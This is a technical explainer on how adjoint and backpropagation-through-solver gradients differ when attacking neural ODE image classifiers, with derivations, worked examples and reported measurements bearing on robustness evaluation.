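# Adjoint gradients and backpropagation through the solver in adversarial attacks on neural ODEs

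## Neural ODE classifiers and the gradient an attacker needs

A neural ordinary differential equation, or neural ODE, is a neural network layer that treats its input as the starting state of a differential equation and computes its output by solving the equation numerically over a fixed time. A small neural network gives the state's rate of change at each moment. Researchers have built image classifiers around such layers, and several groups have proposed them as a defense against adversarial examples, which are inputs with small, deliberate changes that make a classifier give the wrong answer. Testing that defense requires attacking it, and the standard attacks use the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to its input. There is more than one way to compute this gradient for a neural ODE, and the results can disagree. An attack that follows a bad gradient may fail even if the model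 is not robust.

### From residual network to differential equation

The idea comes from residual networks, a common design for image recognition in which each layer adds a correction to its input instead of replacing it. If zₖ is the state after k layers, the next state is

zₖ₊₁ = zₖ + fₖ(zₖ),

where fₖ is the small network inside that layer. Chen, Rubanova and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, considered what happens as the layers multiply and the corrections shrink. In the limit the state changes continuously, according to

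dz/dt = f(z, t), for t from 0 to T.

In a neural ODE, time takes the place of layer number. The input is z(0), the output is z(T), and a single network f replaces the whole stack of layers. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Chen and colleagues reached a test error of 0.42% with 0.22 million parameters, compared with 0.41% for a residual network with 0.60 million.

In a classifier, the neural ODE usually sits between a feature extractor and a linear layer. The feature extractor φ, often a convolutional network, turns the image x into z(0) = φ(x). The ODE layer carries z(0) to z(T), and the linear layer turns z(T) into one score, or logit, per class. The classifier predicts the class with the largest logit. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) tests SODEF, a neural ODE defense with roughly this structure and T = 5.

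The hope of robustness rests on stability theory. Zakwan, Xu and Ferrari Trecate (2025), in *Robust Convolution Neural ODEs via Contractivity-promoting regularization*, work with contractive dynamics, in which any two solutions approach each other exponentially:

‖ẑ(t) − z(t)‖ ≤ e^(−ρt) ‖ẑ(0) − z(0)‖, with ρ > 0.

In a contractive neural ODE, a small disturbance of the features shrinks before it reaches the linear layer. Zakwan and colleagues added a training penalty for violations of contraction, and on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small images of clothing) they report average accuracy under attack up to 30% higher than for a plain neural ODE. Their general penalty acts only at the states the solver visits during training, so it encourages contraction but doesn't guarantee it everywhere. A feature extractor placed before the ODE layer may also amplify the disturbance before the layer can shrink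 it. For both reasons, the robustness of such a model has to be tested by experiment.

### What the solver computes

When f is a neural network there is almost never a formula for z(T), so a program has to approximate it in steps. The simplest scheme is Euler's method with step size h:

zₖ₊₁ = zₖ + h · f(zₖ, tₖ).

Euler's method follows the current slope in a straight line for a time h, then evaluates the slope again. With h = 1, the update is that of a residual network. For dz/dt = −z with z(0) = 1, the exact value at T = 1 is about 0.368. Two Euler steps give 0.25, and four give 0.316.

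Runge-Kutta methods are more accurate because they evaluate f several times within a step and combine the slopes. Heun's method, one of the simplest, takes a trial Euler step, then redoes it with the average of the slopes at its start and end. Two Heun steps on the same example use as many evaluations as four Euler steps but give a more accurate result, 0.391. *Learning Differential Equations that are Easy to Solve* (2020) states that, for a method of order m, the error of one sufficiently small step is at most a constant times h^(m+1). Halving the step therefore cuts that bound by a factor of 64 for a fifth-order method such as Dormand-Prince, a popular choice for neural ODEs.

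Many neural ODEs use an adaptive solver, which sets its own step sizes as it goes. *On Neural Differential Equations* (2022), a thesis that also serves as a survey of the field, describes the usual procedure. At each step the solver produces a candidate for the next state and an estimate of the error in each component. It divides each error by a scale,

scale = ATOL + RTOL · max(|zₖ|, |candidate|),

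where the user has chosen the absolute tolerance ATOL (say 10⁻⁶) and the relative tolerance RTOL (say 10⁻³), and it averages the results into a single ratio r. If r ≤ 1, the solver accepts the candidate and moves on. If r > 1, it rejects the candidate and tries again from the same point with a smaller step. After an accepted step, too, it adjusts the size of the next one, with typical limits of a tenfold increase and a fivefold cut.

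The number of steps thus varies from one image to the next, and even a slight change to an image can make the solver reject a step it would otherwise have accepted. The tolerance is also part of the model, since changing it changes the network's behavior, as Chen and colleagues note.

Ott, Hennig and colleagues (2020) showed how much the choice of solver can matter in *When are Neural ODE Solutions Proper ODEs?*. They trained neural ODEs at a range of step sizes on two synthetic tasks, on MNIST and on CIFAR-10 (small color photographs in ten classes), then tested them with other step sizes and other solvers. Models trained with fine steps did equally well under any solver at least as accurate as the one used in training, but models trained with coarse steps lost accuracy sharply when the new solver was more accurate. In some of the coarse-step models, the computed paths crossed, which solutions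 of a well-behaved ODE of this kind cannot do. The network f had adapted to its solver's errors, so it made good predictions only with that solver.

The attacker therefore targets f together with the deployed solver, meaning the exact numerical method, step-size rule, tolerance and precision the model uses for prediction.

### How an attack uses the gradient

Given an image x with correct label y, an adversarial example is an image x + δ that the classifier gets wrong even though δ is small, meaning that ‖δ‖ ≤ ε in some norm. Every pixel value of x + δ must also stay in its valid range. The most common norm is ℓ∞, the largest change to any single pixel value, and evaluations on CIFAR-10 often set ε = 8/255, which is eight brightness levels out of 255. In the white-box threat model, the attacker has full access to the classifier. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye,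 Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines this access to include the architecture, the weights and the defense, excluding only the random numbers that a randomized defense draws at test time. For a neural ODE, the attacker also knows the deployed solver.

The attacker looks for a δ that makes the loss L large, where L measures how badly the classifier does on the true label. Projected gradient descent (PGD) searches by repeating one update:

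xᵢ₊₁ = Π[ xᵢ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xᵢ, y)) ].

Each pixel moves by a step α in whichever direction raises the loss, and the projection Π clips the result back to within ε of the original image. *Soft Adversarial Training Can Retain Natural Accuracy* (2022) presents PGD as an extension of the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) popularized PGD. According to *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026), PGD with several random starting points is still the reference attack for ℓ∞ bounds. Athalye and colleagues ran their iterative attacks for 100 to 10,000 iterations.

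For a neural ODE classifier the chain rule splits the gradient into three factors:

∇ₓL = (∂φ/∂x)ᵀ · (∂z(T)/∂z(0))ᵀ · ∂L/∂z(T).

Ordinary backpropagation supplies the outer two factors. The middle factor is the derivative of the final state with respect to the starting state, and computing it involves the solver. ℓ∞ PGD uses only the sign of each gradient component, so an error in the gradient's length doesn't affect the attack, but a component with the wrong sign moves its pixel in the wrong direction.

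Evaluations of neural ODEs also use several other attacks. The Carlini-Wagner (CW) loss replaces the usual cross-entropy with the margin between the highest wrong logit and the correct one. Transfer attacks construct the perturbation on a surrogate model and apply it to the target. Gradient-free attacks use only the model's outputs. Square Attack uses its scores, while RayS needs only the predicted label. AutoAttack, from *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), combines two self-tuning versions of PGD with FAB and Square Attack, and counts an image as robust only if all four fail on it. Three of the four need the gradient, so if the gradient is faulty, the evaluation depends mostly on Square Attack, with its 5,000 queries.

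### Why a failed attack can mislead

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under a given attack. Measuring the true worst case would require finding the most damaging perturbation for every image. A real attack may miss some of these, so, as Croce and colleagues point out, the measured accuracy is an upper bound on the worst-case accuracy. A better attack lowers the measured accuracy even if the model hasn't changed.

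The effect is visible even in conventional networks, which involve no differential equation. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports PGD and AutoAttack results for a set of ImageNet classifiers on the same 1,000 photographs. One wide residual network has a robust accuracy of 48.4% under PGD and 42.4% under AutoAttack, while a small transformer has 46.0% and 43.1%. PGD, the weaker attack, overstates the robustness of both models and ranks them in the wrong order.

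Early experiments with neural ODEs relied on much weaker tests. In the blog post *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations and Adversarial Attacks*, the larger of two networks, trained with an end time of T = 100, kept 92.62% accuracy on images perturbed with FGSM. When the solver stopped at T = 1, the same network's accuracy was 0.59%. The post's author suspects that over a long solve each class settles toward its own equilibrium, which would pull perturbed images back toward it. But a gradient that deteriorates as the solve gets longer would produce the same pattern, and results from a one-step attack can't show which explanation is correct.

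Gradient masking is the general name for this second possibility: the gradients are useless to an attacker while adversarial examples still exist. Athalye and colleagues studied defenses whose design makes masking inevitable, and called the result obfuscated gradients. They distinguish three kinds:

- Shattered gradients are nonexistent or incorrect, because the defense contains a non-differentiable operation or because of numerical instability.
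- Stochastic gradients arise when a defense is random, so that a single sample gives a poor estimate of the true gradient.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients arise in very deep computations, such as a loop that feeds its output back in as input many times.

Athalye and colleagues found that seven of nine defenses accepted at a leading machine learning conference in 2018 relied on obfuscated gradients, and they broke six of the seven completely and one in part. Numerical instability, which they list as a cause of shattered gradients, is the cause that matters most for neural ODEs. Even if a neural ODE is smooth and has no randomness or deliberate obstacles, an attacker can get an incorrect gradient because a numerical method lost accuracy. A long solve can also produce vanishing or exploding gradients, since it amounts to a very deep network.

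Much of the practice around neural ODE gradients comes from training, where errors do less damage than in an attack. *On Neural Differential Equations* describes a shortcut that loosens the error control on part of the gradient computation. It reduced the computation in the backward pass by 40% to 62% on two families of related models without hurting their performance. This is unsurprising because later updates can correct a slightly wrong one, and evaluating the finished model requires no gradients.

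If PGD finds an adversarial example, running the classifier on it confirms the success, even if the gradient was inaccurate. Athalye and colleagues broke several defenses with approximate gradients, though this took extra iterations. But if the gradient error is large enough to make PGD miss an adversarial example, no similar check reveals the mistake, and the evaluator records the image as robust.

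The attacker targets a program made up of a feature extractor, a particular sequence of solver steps in finite precision, and a linear layer. Blondel and Roulet (2024), in *The Elements of Differentiable Programming*, observe that the correct gradient of such a discretized computation may not match the gradient of the ideal ODE. The attacker can differentiate the solver steps themselves or solve a second differential equation backward in time, and needs to know which method gives the gradient of the program.

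## Deriving the two gradients and measuring the gap between them

Backpropagation through the solver's steps and the adjoint method, which solves a second differential equation, both start from ∂L/∂z(T) and carry this vector back to time 0. For a given model, the gap between the two resulting gradients depends mainly on the solver's step size.

### The adjoint equation

Suppose a small change δz(0) in the starting state shifts the whole path z(t) by δz(t). To first order, the shift obeys a linear equation,

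d(δz)/dt = J(t) δz,

where J(t) is the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives ∂f/∂z, at the point z(t). Solving this equation forward gives the effect of one particular change. An attacker needs the effect of every possible change, which would take a separate solve for each component of z(0).

The adjoint method gets all of these effects from a single backward solve. The idea is to find a vector a(t) whose product with δz(t) stays constant along the path. The product changes at the rate

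d(aᵀδz)/dt = (da/dt)ᵀ δz + aᵀ J δz,

and this is zero for every δz if

da/dt = −J(t)ᵀ a.

This is the adjoint equation. Setting a(T) = ∂L/∂z(T) makes the product a(T)ᵀδz(T) the first-order change in the loss. The product has the same value at time 0, so a(0)ᵀδz(0) is also that change, and a(0) must be ∂L/∂z(0). Backpropagation through the feature extractor then turns a(0) into a gradient with respect to the pixels.

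*A note on the adjoint method for neural ordinary differential equation network* (Hu, 2024) also derives the adjoint equation from small perturbations, but it perturbs the weights. Blondel and Roulet prove the input and weight versions together. An attack needs only a(0), while training also needs an integral involving a(t) to get the weight gradient.

The derivation so far uses no solver, so a(0) is the exact gradient for the ideal ODE. In practice, a program has to solve the adjoint equation numerically, and the result is the adjoint gradient. Deriving the adjoint equation first and discretizing it afterward is usually called optimize-then-discretize.

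### Differentiating the solver's steps

Discretize-then-optimize starts from the program. An Euler step adds h · f(zₖ, tₖ) to zₖ, so its derivative with respect to zₖ is I + hJₖ, where Jₖ is the Jacobian of f at zₖ. The chain rule gives

aₖ = (I + hJₖ)ᵀ aₖ₊₁,

starting from aₙ = ∂L/∂zₙ after n steps. This is ordinary backpropagation through a residual network with n layers, and a₀ is the discrete gradient. Zhang and Zhao (2023), in *A Memory-Efficient Neural Ordinary Differential Equation Framework Based on High-Level Adjoint Differentiation*, give the general rule: whatever the one-step method, multiply aₖ₊₁ by the transposed derivative of the step. The rule also covers an adaptive solver, as long as one treats the accepted step sizes as constants.

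The discrete gradient is exact for the program at any step size, apart from rounding. *Differentiating through Stochastic Differential Equations* (2026) contrasts this with the adjoint gradient, which is an approximation that becomes exact only as the step size goes to zero.

To see where the two separate, apply Euler's method to the adjoint equation. The backward solver stands at time tₖ₊₁ and uses the slope there, so it computes

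aₖ = (I + hJₖ₊₁)ᵀ aₖ₊₁.

The formula is the same except that the Jacobian comes from the end of the forward step instead of its start. *Discretize-Optimize vs. Optimize-Discretize for Time-Series Regression and Continuous Normalizing Flows* (Onken and Ruthotto, 2020) describes the difference as a shift of the index. For a single step, *ANODE* (Gholami, Keutzer and Biros, 2019) describes the adjoint calculation as backpropagating through the network f as if its input had been the step's output.

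Both formulas are reasonable discretizations of the same equation, but only one is the derivative of the forward program, so the gradients differ even without a programming mistake. *Zero-Shot Size Transfer for Neural ODEs on Sparse Random Graphs* (2026), which sets out both calculations on one Euler time grid, also notes that the adjoint gradient depends on the discretization chosen for it.

### Three procedures called "adjoint"

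The Jacobian in the adjoint equation depends on z(t), so the backward pass needs the states as well as a(t). Programs get them in different ways, and the literature uses the word "adjoint" for at least three procedures:

- The backsolve adjoint keeps only the final state. It solves the original ODE backward from there, alongside the adjoint equation, and evaluates the Jacobian at the recomputed states. Chen and colleagues proposed this form for neural ODEs. It suffers from the index shift and also from reconstruction error, since the recomputed states differ from those of the forward solve.
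- The continuous adjoint with stored states keeps the forward path and solves only the adjoint equation backward. Where the backward solver needs a state between two stored times, it interpolates. Melchers, Crommelin and colleagues (2023), in *Comparison of neural closure models for discretised PDEs*, use this version under the name "interpolating adjoint method". It has no reconstruction error, but the index shift or its equivalent remains.
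- The discrete adjoint is the recurrence derived from the solver's own steps. It is the same calculation as backpropagation through the solver and gives the discrete gradient.

A method's name therefore doesn't reliably indicate which gradient it computes. Gholami and colleagues call ANODE an adjoint-based framework, and Zhang and Zhao put "adjoint differentiation" in their title, yet both systems compute the discrete gradient. If a robustness evaluation reports only that it used "the adjoint method", readers can't tell whether the attack followed the right gradient.

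### How the gap depends on step size

In one Euler step, the state moves by h·f(zₖ). The Jacobian therefore changes by roughly h times the second derivatives of f times f itself, and the recurrence multiplies that change by another h. Zhang and Zhao turn this into a bound. If both calculations start a step with the same aₖ₊₁, their results differ by at most

h² · ‖H f(zₖ)‖ · ‖aₖ₊₁‖,

where H contains the second derivatives of f at a point between zₖ and zₖ₊₁. The bound assumes that f doesn't depend explicitly on time.

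A solve to time T takes T/h steps, so errors of order h² per step add up to a total of order h. Multiplying out the two recurrences shows this directly. With Mₖ = I + hJₖ,

discrete: a₀ = M₀ᵀ M₁ᵀ ⋯ Mₙ₋₁ᵀ aₙ

adjoint with stored states: a₀ = M₁ᵀ ⋯ Mₙ₋₁ᵀ Mₙᵀ aₙ.

The products share every factor from M₁ᵀ to Mₙ₋₁ᵀ. The discrete gradient also has a factor from the first state, and the adjoint gradient has one from the last. These two extra factors each differ from the identity by order h, so the gradients also differ by order h. But the shared product multiplies this difference, and it can be large over a long solve.

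Gholami and colleagues also give the order as O(dt), but then conclude that the error "can become quite large for small time step sizes". Their abstract repeats this claim, but it must be a slip, because an error proportional to dt grows with the step size.

If f is linear in z and doesn't depend on time, its Jacobian is the same everywhere and the gap is zero for Euler's method. Even the backsolve adjoint gives the correct input gradient, because a(t) no longer depends on the states, although the weight gradient still depends on them. A test on a linear model can therefore make an attack gradient look more reliable than it will be on a neural network.

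### An example with the wrong sign

A one-dimensional ODE is enough to show how the gap can defeat an attack. Take

dz/dt = −z², z(0) = 1.2, T = 1,

and let the deployed solver take two Euler steps of size h = 0.5. The forward states are 1.2, 0.48 and 0.3648. Since ∂f/∂z = −2z, each factor 1 + h · ∂f/∂z equals 1 − z.

The discrete gradient of the final state uses the states at the start of each step:

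(1 − 1.2)(1 − 0.48) = −0.104.

The adjoint with stored states uses those at the end of each step:

(1 − 0.48)(1 − 0.3648) = 0.330.

The backsolve adjoint first has to recompute the middle state. Stepping backward from 0.3648, it gets 0.431 instead of 0.48, and its derivative is

(1 − 0.431)(1 − 0.3648) = 0.361.

One more backward step would bring it to a starting state of 0.524, less than half the true value of 1.2.

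The ideal ODE has the solution z(T) = z(0)/(1 + z(0)T), with derivative 1/(1 + 1.2)² = 0.207. Both adjoint gradients are also positive, but the discrete gradient is negative. The discrete gradient is still correct for the program, whose output falls from 0.3648 to 0.3637 when the input rises from 1.20 to 1.21. The same change raises the ideal output from 0.5455 to 0.5475.

Suppose an attacker may change the input by up to 0.1, and the classifier changes its answer if the output exceeds 0.37. An attack using the discrete gradient moves the input down to 1.1, where the output is 0.3725, and succeeds. An attack using either adjoint gradient moves the input up to 1.3, where the output is 0.3515, the lowest in the allowed range. The adjoint gradients are still positive at 1.3, so the attack stays there. An evaluator who relied on this attack would record the input as robust.

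The sign changes because a single Euler step, z − 0.5z², rises until z = 1 and then falls. Starting points beyond 1 land in reversed order, so their paths cross, as Ott and colleagues saw in some models trained with coarse steps. Paths of the ideal ODE can't cross, so in one dimension a higher start always leads to a higher finish. The exact adjoint equation therefore cannot produce the negative sign that the program does.

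Smaller steps remove the disagreement in sign and reduce the gap:

| Euler steps | Discrete gradient | Adjoint, stored states | Backsolve adjoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.104 | 0.330 | 0.361 |
| 4 | 0.112 | 0.213 | 0.254 |
| 8 | 0.164 | 0.204 | 0.229 |

The gap between the discrete gradient and the stored-state adjoint falls from 0.434 to 0.101 and then to 0.040. The last reduction is a factor of 2.5, and this factor approaches 2 as the steps become finer, as expected for a first-order error.

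With many input dimensions, a gradient component can have the wrong sign even when no paths cross, if it is smaller in magnitude than its error. A few such components do little to weaken an attack, because they have the least effect on the loss. The attack fails if the error is large enough to reverse the components that affect the loss most.

### When the two gradients agree

As the step size goes to zero, both gradients approach that of the ideal ODE, provided f is smooth enough. *Global Convergence in Neural ODEs* (2025) proves that, for Euler's method, the two gradients agree in the limit if the activation function and its derivative are both Lipschitz continuous, meaning that neither can change faster than a fixed rate. Smooth activations such as tanh and softplus meet this condition. ReLU does not, because its derivative jumps from 0 to 1 where the input crosses zero.

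When a step crosses such a jump, the Jacobian changes by an amount that does not shrink with the step size h, so the local gap is of order h instead of h². If a path crosses only a limited number of jumps, the total gap still shrinks in proportion to h, but a network with many ReLU units can produce many crossings.

For an adaptive solver, the tolerance takes the place of the step size. *Differentiable Simulation of Hard Contacts with Soft Gradients for Learning and Control* (2025) cites earlier results that the error in the states scales with the tolerance and that the gradient error does too, with constants that depend on how sharply f varies. But the forward and backward solvers usually choose different time points, and Onken and Ruthotto warn that the gradient may then be inaccurate unless the tolerance is small enough.

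The two gradients can also agree exactly at a finite step size, but using the same method in both directions isn't enough. Hu concludes that the adjoint matches backpropagation if and only if both passes use the same scheme and the same time points. The Euler example contradicts a literal reading of this condition, since both passes there use Euler's method on the same grid. The condition holds only if "the same scheme" means that the backward step is the transpose of the forward step, as in Hu's discrete derivation.

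For Runge-Kutta methods, the backward scheme has to form what numerical analysts call a symplectic pair with the forward one. Suppose the forward method combines its slopes with weights bᵢ and uses coefficients cᵢⱼ to construct its trial points. Written as a step from tₖ to tₖ₊₁, the scheme for the adjoint equation needs the same weights and coefficients Cᵢⱼ that satisfy

bᵢCᵢⱼ + bⱼcⱼᵢ = bᵢbⱼ.

It must also evaluate the Jacobian at the forward method's trial points. For Euler's method, b = 1 and c = 0, so C = 1, which gives the implicit Euler method. Running that method backward gives exactly the recurrence of backpropagation. The formula for C fails if a weight is zero, as one is in Dormand-Prince, but backpropagation through the steps still works.

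Solving the adjoint equation with Heun's method and the stored states gives nearly the discrete gradient, even though the scheme is unmatched. The only difference is that backpropagation evaluates one Jacobian at the trial point of the forward step, while the adjoint solver evaluates it at zₖ₊₁. These points are of order h² apart, so the total gap between the gradients is also of order h². In the example above, two Heun steps give 0.250 for the discrete gradient and 0.261 for the stored-state adjoint.

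Gholami and colleagues list second-order Runge-Kutta and implicit methods among the "self adjoint" schemes that remove the inconsistency. In these numbers, however, the explicit second-order Runge-Kutta method reduces the gap without removing it. The implicit midpoint rule does pair with itself, but each step requires solving an equation. Constructing a matching scheme by hand is rarely necessary in practice, since automatic differentiation of the forward steps produces one.

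The two gradients agree in the limit for ODEs, but not always for models with added noise. *Differentiating through Stochastic Differential Equations* shows that naively applying the same approach to a stochastic equation in the common Itô form gives a biased gradient.

### The case for the adjoint gradient

The adjoint gradient approximates the derivative of the ideal equation's solution. This is the derivative a scientist needs when studying how a physical system responds to a change, since the solver is only a tool for approximating the equation. In the example, the ideal derivative is 0.207, and both adjoint gradients are closer to it than the discrete gradient is at every step count. With four steps, the stored-state adjoint gives 0.213 and the discrete gradient is 0.112.

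Shu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Physics, Different Gradients*, build their survey of differentiable physics simulators around this distinction. They ask whether a gradient belongs to the finite computation that ran, the equation it was approximating, or the continuous dynamics. A white-box attack on a deployed classifier needs the gradient of the computation that ran. Shu and colleagues add that when a separately discretized adjoint doesn't match the forward program, it needn't give the gradient of any other objective either. An attack that follows such an adjoint may therefore not be climbing any loss function.

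An attacker still has reasons to try the adjoint gradient. The ideal ODE can be smoother than the program, since an adaptive solver may switch to a different sequence of steps when the input changes slightly. The reversed ordering in the example comes entirely from Euler's method. A perturbation that exploits the ideal dynamics might also be more likely to work under several solvers than one that exploits a particular solver's errors.

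The advantage in transferring perturbations between solvers is plausible but limited. Ott and colleagues saw stability across solvers in models trained with fine steps, and it also appears in a continuous normalizing flow, a type of density model. Onken and Ruthotto trained this model with fixed Runge-Kutta steps of 0.25 and got a test loss of 10.45. With steps of 0.05, or an adaptive solver with a tight tolerance, the loss was 10.50. With steps of 1.0 it fell to 8.92, but this lower loss was misleading because the model could no longer invert its mapping accurately. Perturbations should transfer most easily between accurate solvers, where the two gradients nearly agree. With a coarse solver, the adjoint gradient can provide additional starting points for an attack, but it can't replace the gradient from backpropagation through the solver.

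Melchers and colleagues point out that the adjoint method requires derivatives only of f, so it also works when the solver is black-box software that can't be differentiated through. But a white-box attacker knows the solver's method and can usually write a differentiable copy of it.

### Measured gaps

Most direct measurements of the gap come from training and cover gradients with respect to the weights, or to the weights and inputs together. Onken and Ruthotto trained a small neural ODE to reproduce a two-variable time series, once by backpropagating through a solver with fixed fourth-order Runge-Kutta steps and once using adjoint gradients with adaptive Dormand-Prince. To test a gradient g, they moved the weights a distance s in a random direction v and compared the actual change in the loss with the predicted change, s·gᵀv. If the gradient is correct, the prediction error shrinks in proportion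 to s², while the change in the loss shrinks only in proportion to s.

The discrete gradient passed at both training iterations shown, 14 and 24. The adjoint gradient passed at iteration 14 but failed at iteration 24. There, the error in the predicted change was larger than the actual change at every distance tested, so the prediction must have had the wrong sign or been more than twice the true size. The test covers one model and one direction, so it shows that the adjoint gradient can be badly wrong in ordinary use but not how often it is.

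Such errors don't always make the trained model worse. On five public density-estimation data sets, Onken and Ruthotto reached similar test losses with either gradient. The discrete approach cut training time by 39% to 97% on six of their seven problems, partly because it used fewer solver steps. On the seventh it was slower, because its memory use required smaller batches.

Melchers and colleagues found that the choice of gradient had a lasting effect on accuracy. They trained a network to correct a coarse simulation of Burgers' equation, a simple model of waves that steepen into shocks. The model trained with discrete gradients had a test error of 0.0264, and the one trained with the adjoint had 0.0312. Without any correction, the error was 0.104. This adjoint used the stored forward solution, so backward reconstruction can't explain the difference. They attribute it to gradient error,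 which makes training settle where the true gradient and the error cancel rather than at a minimum of the loss. However, the discrete version used fixed steps and the adjoint version adaptive ones, so the type of gradient wasn't the only difference between them.

Kidger, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient and Accurate Gradients for Neural SDEs*, measured the gap against step size on a small neural network model with random noise and a 32-dimensional state. They compared the discrete gradient with a backsolve adjoint, dividing the summed absolute difference by the size of the larger gradient:

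| Step size | Midpoint method | Heun's method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.4% | 14% |
| 1/4 | 1.1% | 5.9% |
| 1/16 | 0.26% | 1.4% |
| 1/64 | 0.072% | 0.29% |

At the finer settings, reducing the step size fourfold cuts the error by a factor of about four to five. Kidger and colleagues also tested their reversible Heun method, which recovers each earlier state from the later one by an exact formula. With this method, the gap between the two gradients stayed at the level of rounding error, below 10⁻¹⁴, at every step size.

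These percentages give a rough estimate of how much the gradient error weakens a sign-based attack. A component has the wrong sign only if its error is at least as large as its true value. With a relative error of 9.4%, the components with the wrong sign account for at most about 10% of the true gradient's total size. Each of them lowers the loss instead of raising it, so a small attack step loses at most about 21% of its first-order effect. With an error of 1.1%, it loses at most about 2%. The percentages combine input and weight gradients, so the estimate applies only if the input gradient is about as accurate as the whole. On a model this small and well-behaved, then, the gap would slow an attack but not defeat it.

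In the newest measurement, which comes from physics simulation, Shu and colleagues compared the exact derivative of a simulator's solver iterations with an adjoint of the equation that those iterations approximate. Using the wrong one hurt the optimization most when the solver ran the fewest iterations. How much of this harm remained with more iterations depended on where the target data came from. They conclude that the choice between the two determines whether a gradient check can pass, but that the length of the simulation and the conditioning of the problem usually have more influence on whether the optimization succeeds.

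## When the backward solve loses the forward path

The backsolve adjoint recomputes the forward states from the final one. If the recomputed states are wrong, the adjoint equation uses Jacobians evaluated at points off the forward path. On the small model that Kidger, Foster and colleagues measured, the backsolve adjoint differed from the discrete gradient by at most 14%. But the gradient can be wrong by a factor of a hundred or more when the dynamics contract strongly, which many stability-based defenses are designed to produce.

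### How the error builds up

The last forward step of Euler's method is zₙ = zₙ₋₁ + h · f(zₙ₋₁). The backward solver has only zₙ, so it subtracts the slope there instead of the slope at zₙ₋₁. It arrives at

z̄ₙ₋₁ = zₙ − h · f(zₙ) = zₙ₋₁ − h · [f(zₙ) − f(zₙ₋₁)].

The bracket is of order h, so the first backward step has an error of order h². The second step starts from the wrong state, so it keeps that error and adds its own. The reconstruction error at time 0 combines the errors from every step, after the dynamics have stretched or shrunk each one.

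Sometimes the end state doesn't contain enough information to recover the path. Gholami and colleagues give the example of the residual step z + a · max(0, z), which maps both −2 and 1 to −2 when a = −3. Exact solutions of an ODE with a Lipschitz f never merge like this, but a solver that takes coarse steps can merge them.

### The theorem on round-trip error

Zhuang, Dvornek and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Checkpoint Adjoint Method for Gradient Estimation in Neural ODE*, analyzed a solve from 0 to T and back with a method of order p. In one step from zₖ, such a method makes an error h^(p+1) · lₖ, where lₖ depends on f. Let Dₖ be the derivative of the exact final state with respect to the state at time tₖ, so that Dₖ carries a small error from tₖ forward to T. Their Theorem 3.2 gives the error of the forward solve as

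G(0→T) = Σₖ h^(p+1) Dₖ lₖ + O(h^(p+1)),

and the error of the reconstructed starting state as

G(0→T→0) = Σₖ [ h^(p+1) Dₖ lₖ + (−h)^(p+1) D̄ₖ⁻¹ l̄ₖ ] + O(h^(p+1)).

The bars mark quantities on the backward path, where the step size is −h. For small steps the two paths nearly coincide, and each term of the sum becomes h^(p+1) eₖ lₖ, with

eₖ = Dₖ + (−1)^(p+1) Dₖ⁻¹.

Zhuang and colleagues then ask whether the forward and backward errors could cancel. They argue that if p is odd, the two parts of eₖ have the same sign, so they cannot cancel. If p is even, the parts cancel only when Dₖ is the identity, in which case the ODE layer has learned nothing useful.

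The argument has a flaw. It adds an error at time T to an error at time 0 without first carrying the former back. Kim, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Stiff Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, include this step for a linear equation. For dz/dt = −λz, their formula gives a round-trip error of

e^(λT) · ε_forward + ε_backward.

Carrying every error back to time 0 in the general case, with the same steps in both directions, gives a leading term of

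Σₖ h^(p+1) [1 + (−1)^(p+1)] Eₖ lₖ,

where Eₖ carries a small error from tₖ back to 0. For odd p the forward and backward errors double. For even p they cancel at this order, whatever the flow, and leave a smaller error. The equation dz/dt = −z with z(0) = 1 and T = 1 shows both cases. These are the starting values that the backward solve recovers:

| Steps each way | Euler (order 1) | Heun (order 2) |
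|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5625 | 1.0315 |
| 4 | 0.7725 | 1.0039 |
| 8 | 0.8816 | 1.0005 |

Halving the step cuts the Heun error by a factor of eight, rather than the factor of four normal for a second-order method. So Zhuang and colleagues are right that the reconstruction is generally inexact, but their theorem overstates the error for even-order methods with fixed steps. This exception rarely helps in practice, because Dormand-Prince has order five and an adaptive solver generally chooses different time points on the way back, which prevents the forward and backward errors from cancelling.

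### Demonstrations on oscillators and images

Zhuang and colleagues tried the round trip on the van der Pol equation, a standard model of an oscillator:

dy₁/dt = y₂, dy₂/dt = (0.15 − y₁²) y₂ − y₁.

The first test started at (2, 0) and used MATLAB's adaptive solver ode45 with its default settings. The backward path visibly departed from the forward one. In a second test, the starting state was an image and f was a convolution with a random 3×3 kernel. The backward solve returned a different image from the original.

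Gholami and colleagues ran a similar test on a handwritten digit, using one convolution with random Gaussian weights. The recovered image did not resemble the digit with either ReLU or leaky ReLU activation. An adaptive Runge-Kutta solver didn't help with ReLU, leaky ReLU, softplus or no activation. They also tried dz/dt = max(0, Wz) with a random matrix W. In 100 dimensions, solving forward and then backward needed 10,000 steps to reach single-precision accuracy, but rescaling W to a norm of about 1 made reversal practical.

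These networks were untrained, so the tests show that reconstruction can fail but not how often it fails in a trained classifier. The tests also measure how well the state is reconstructed, whereas an attack needs the gradient. For a convolution without an activation, which is linear, the backsolve adjoint can completely fail to reconstruct the image and still give the correct input gradient.

The same caution applies to a gradient test by Zhuang and colleagues on dz/dt = kz with loss z(T)². The backsolve adjoint had a larger error than their own method, which stores the forward path. But the equation is linear, so wrong states in the backward solve could have affected the input gradient only by changing the adaptive solver's steps.

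### Why contraction is the bad case

If the forward solve shrinks a direction by a factor of e^(−λT), the backward solve stretches it by e^(λT). In a contractive neural ODE, as Zakwan and colleagues define it, the distance between any two solutions after time T is at most e^(−ρT) times their initial distance. Two end states a distance ε apart must therefore have come from starting states at least ε · e^(ρT) apart. As a result, an error that is harmless in the forward solve can move the reconstructed path far from the forward path.

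The forward paths of models designed to absorb small input disturbances are the hardest to reconstruct, so the backsolve adjoint is least reliable on the models whose robustness most needs testing. The SODEF defense, for example, drives features toward stable equilibria over a solve of length 5. Stronger contraction may make the model more robust, but it also makes the attack gradient worse, so a failed attack using that gradient is weak evidence of robustness.

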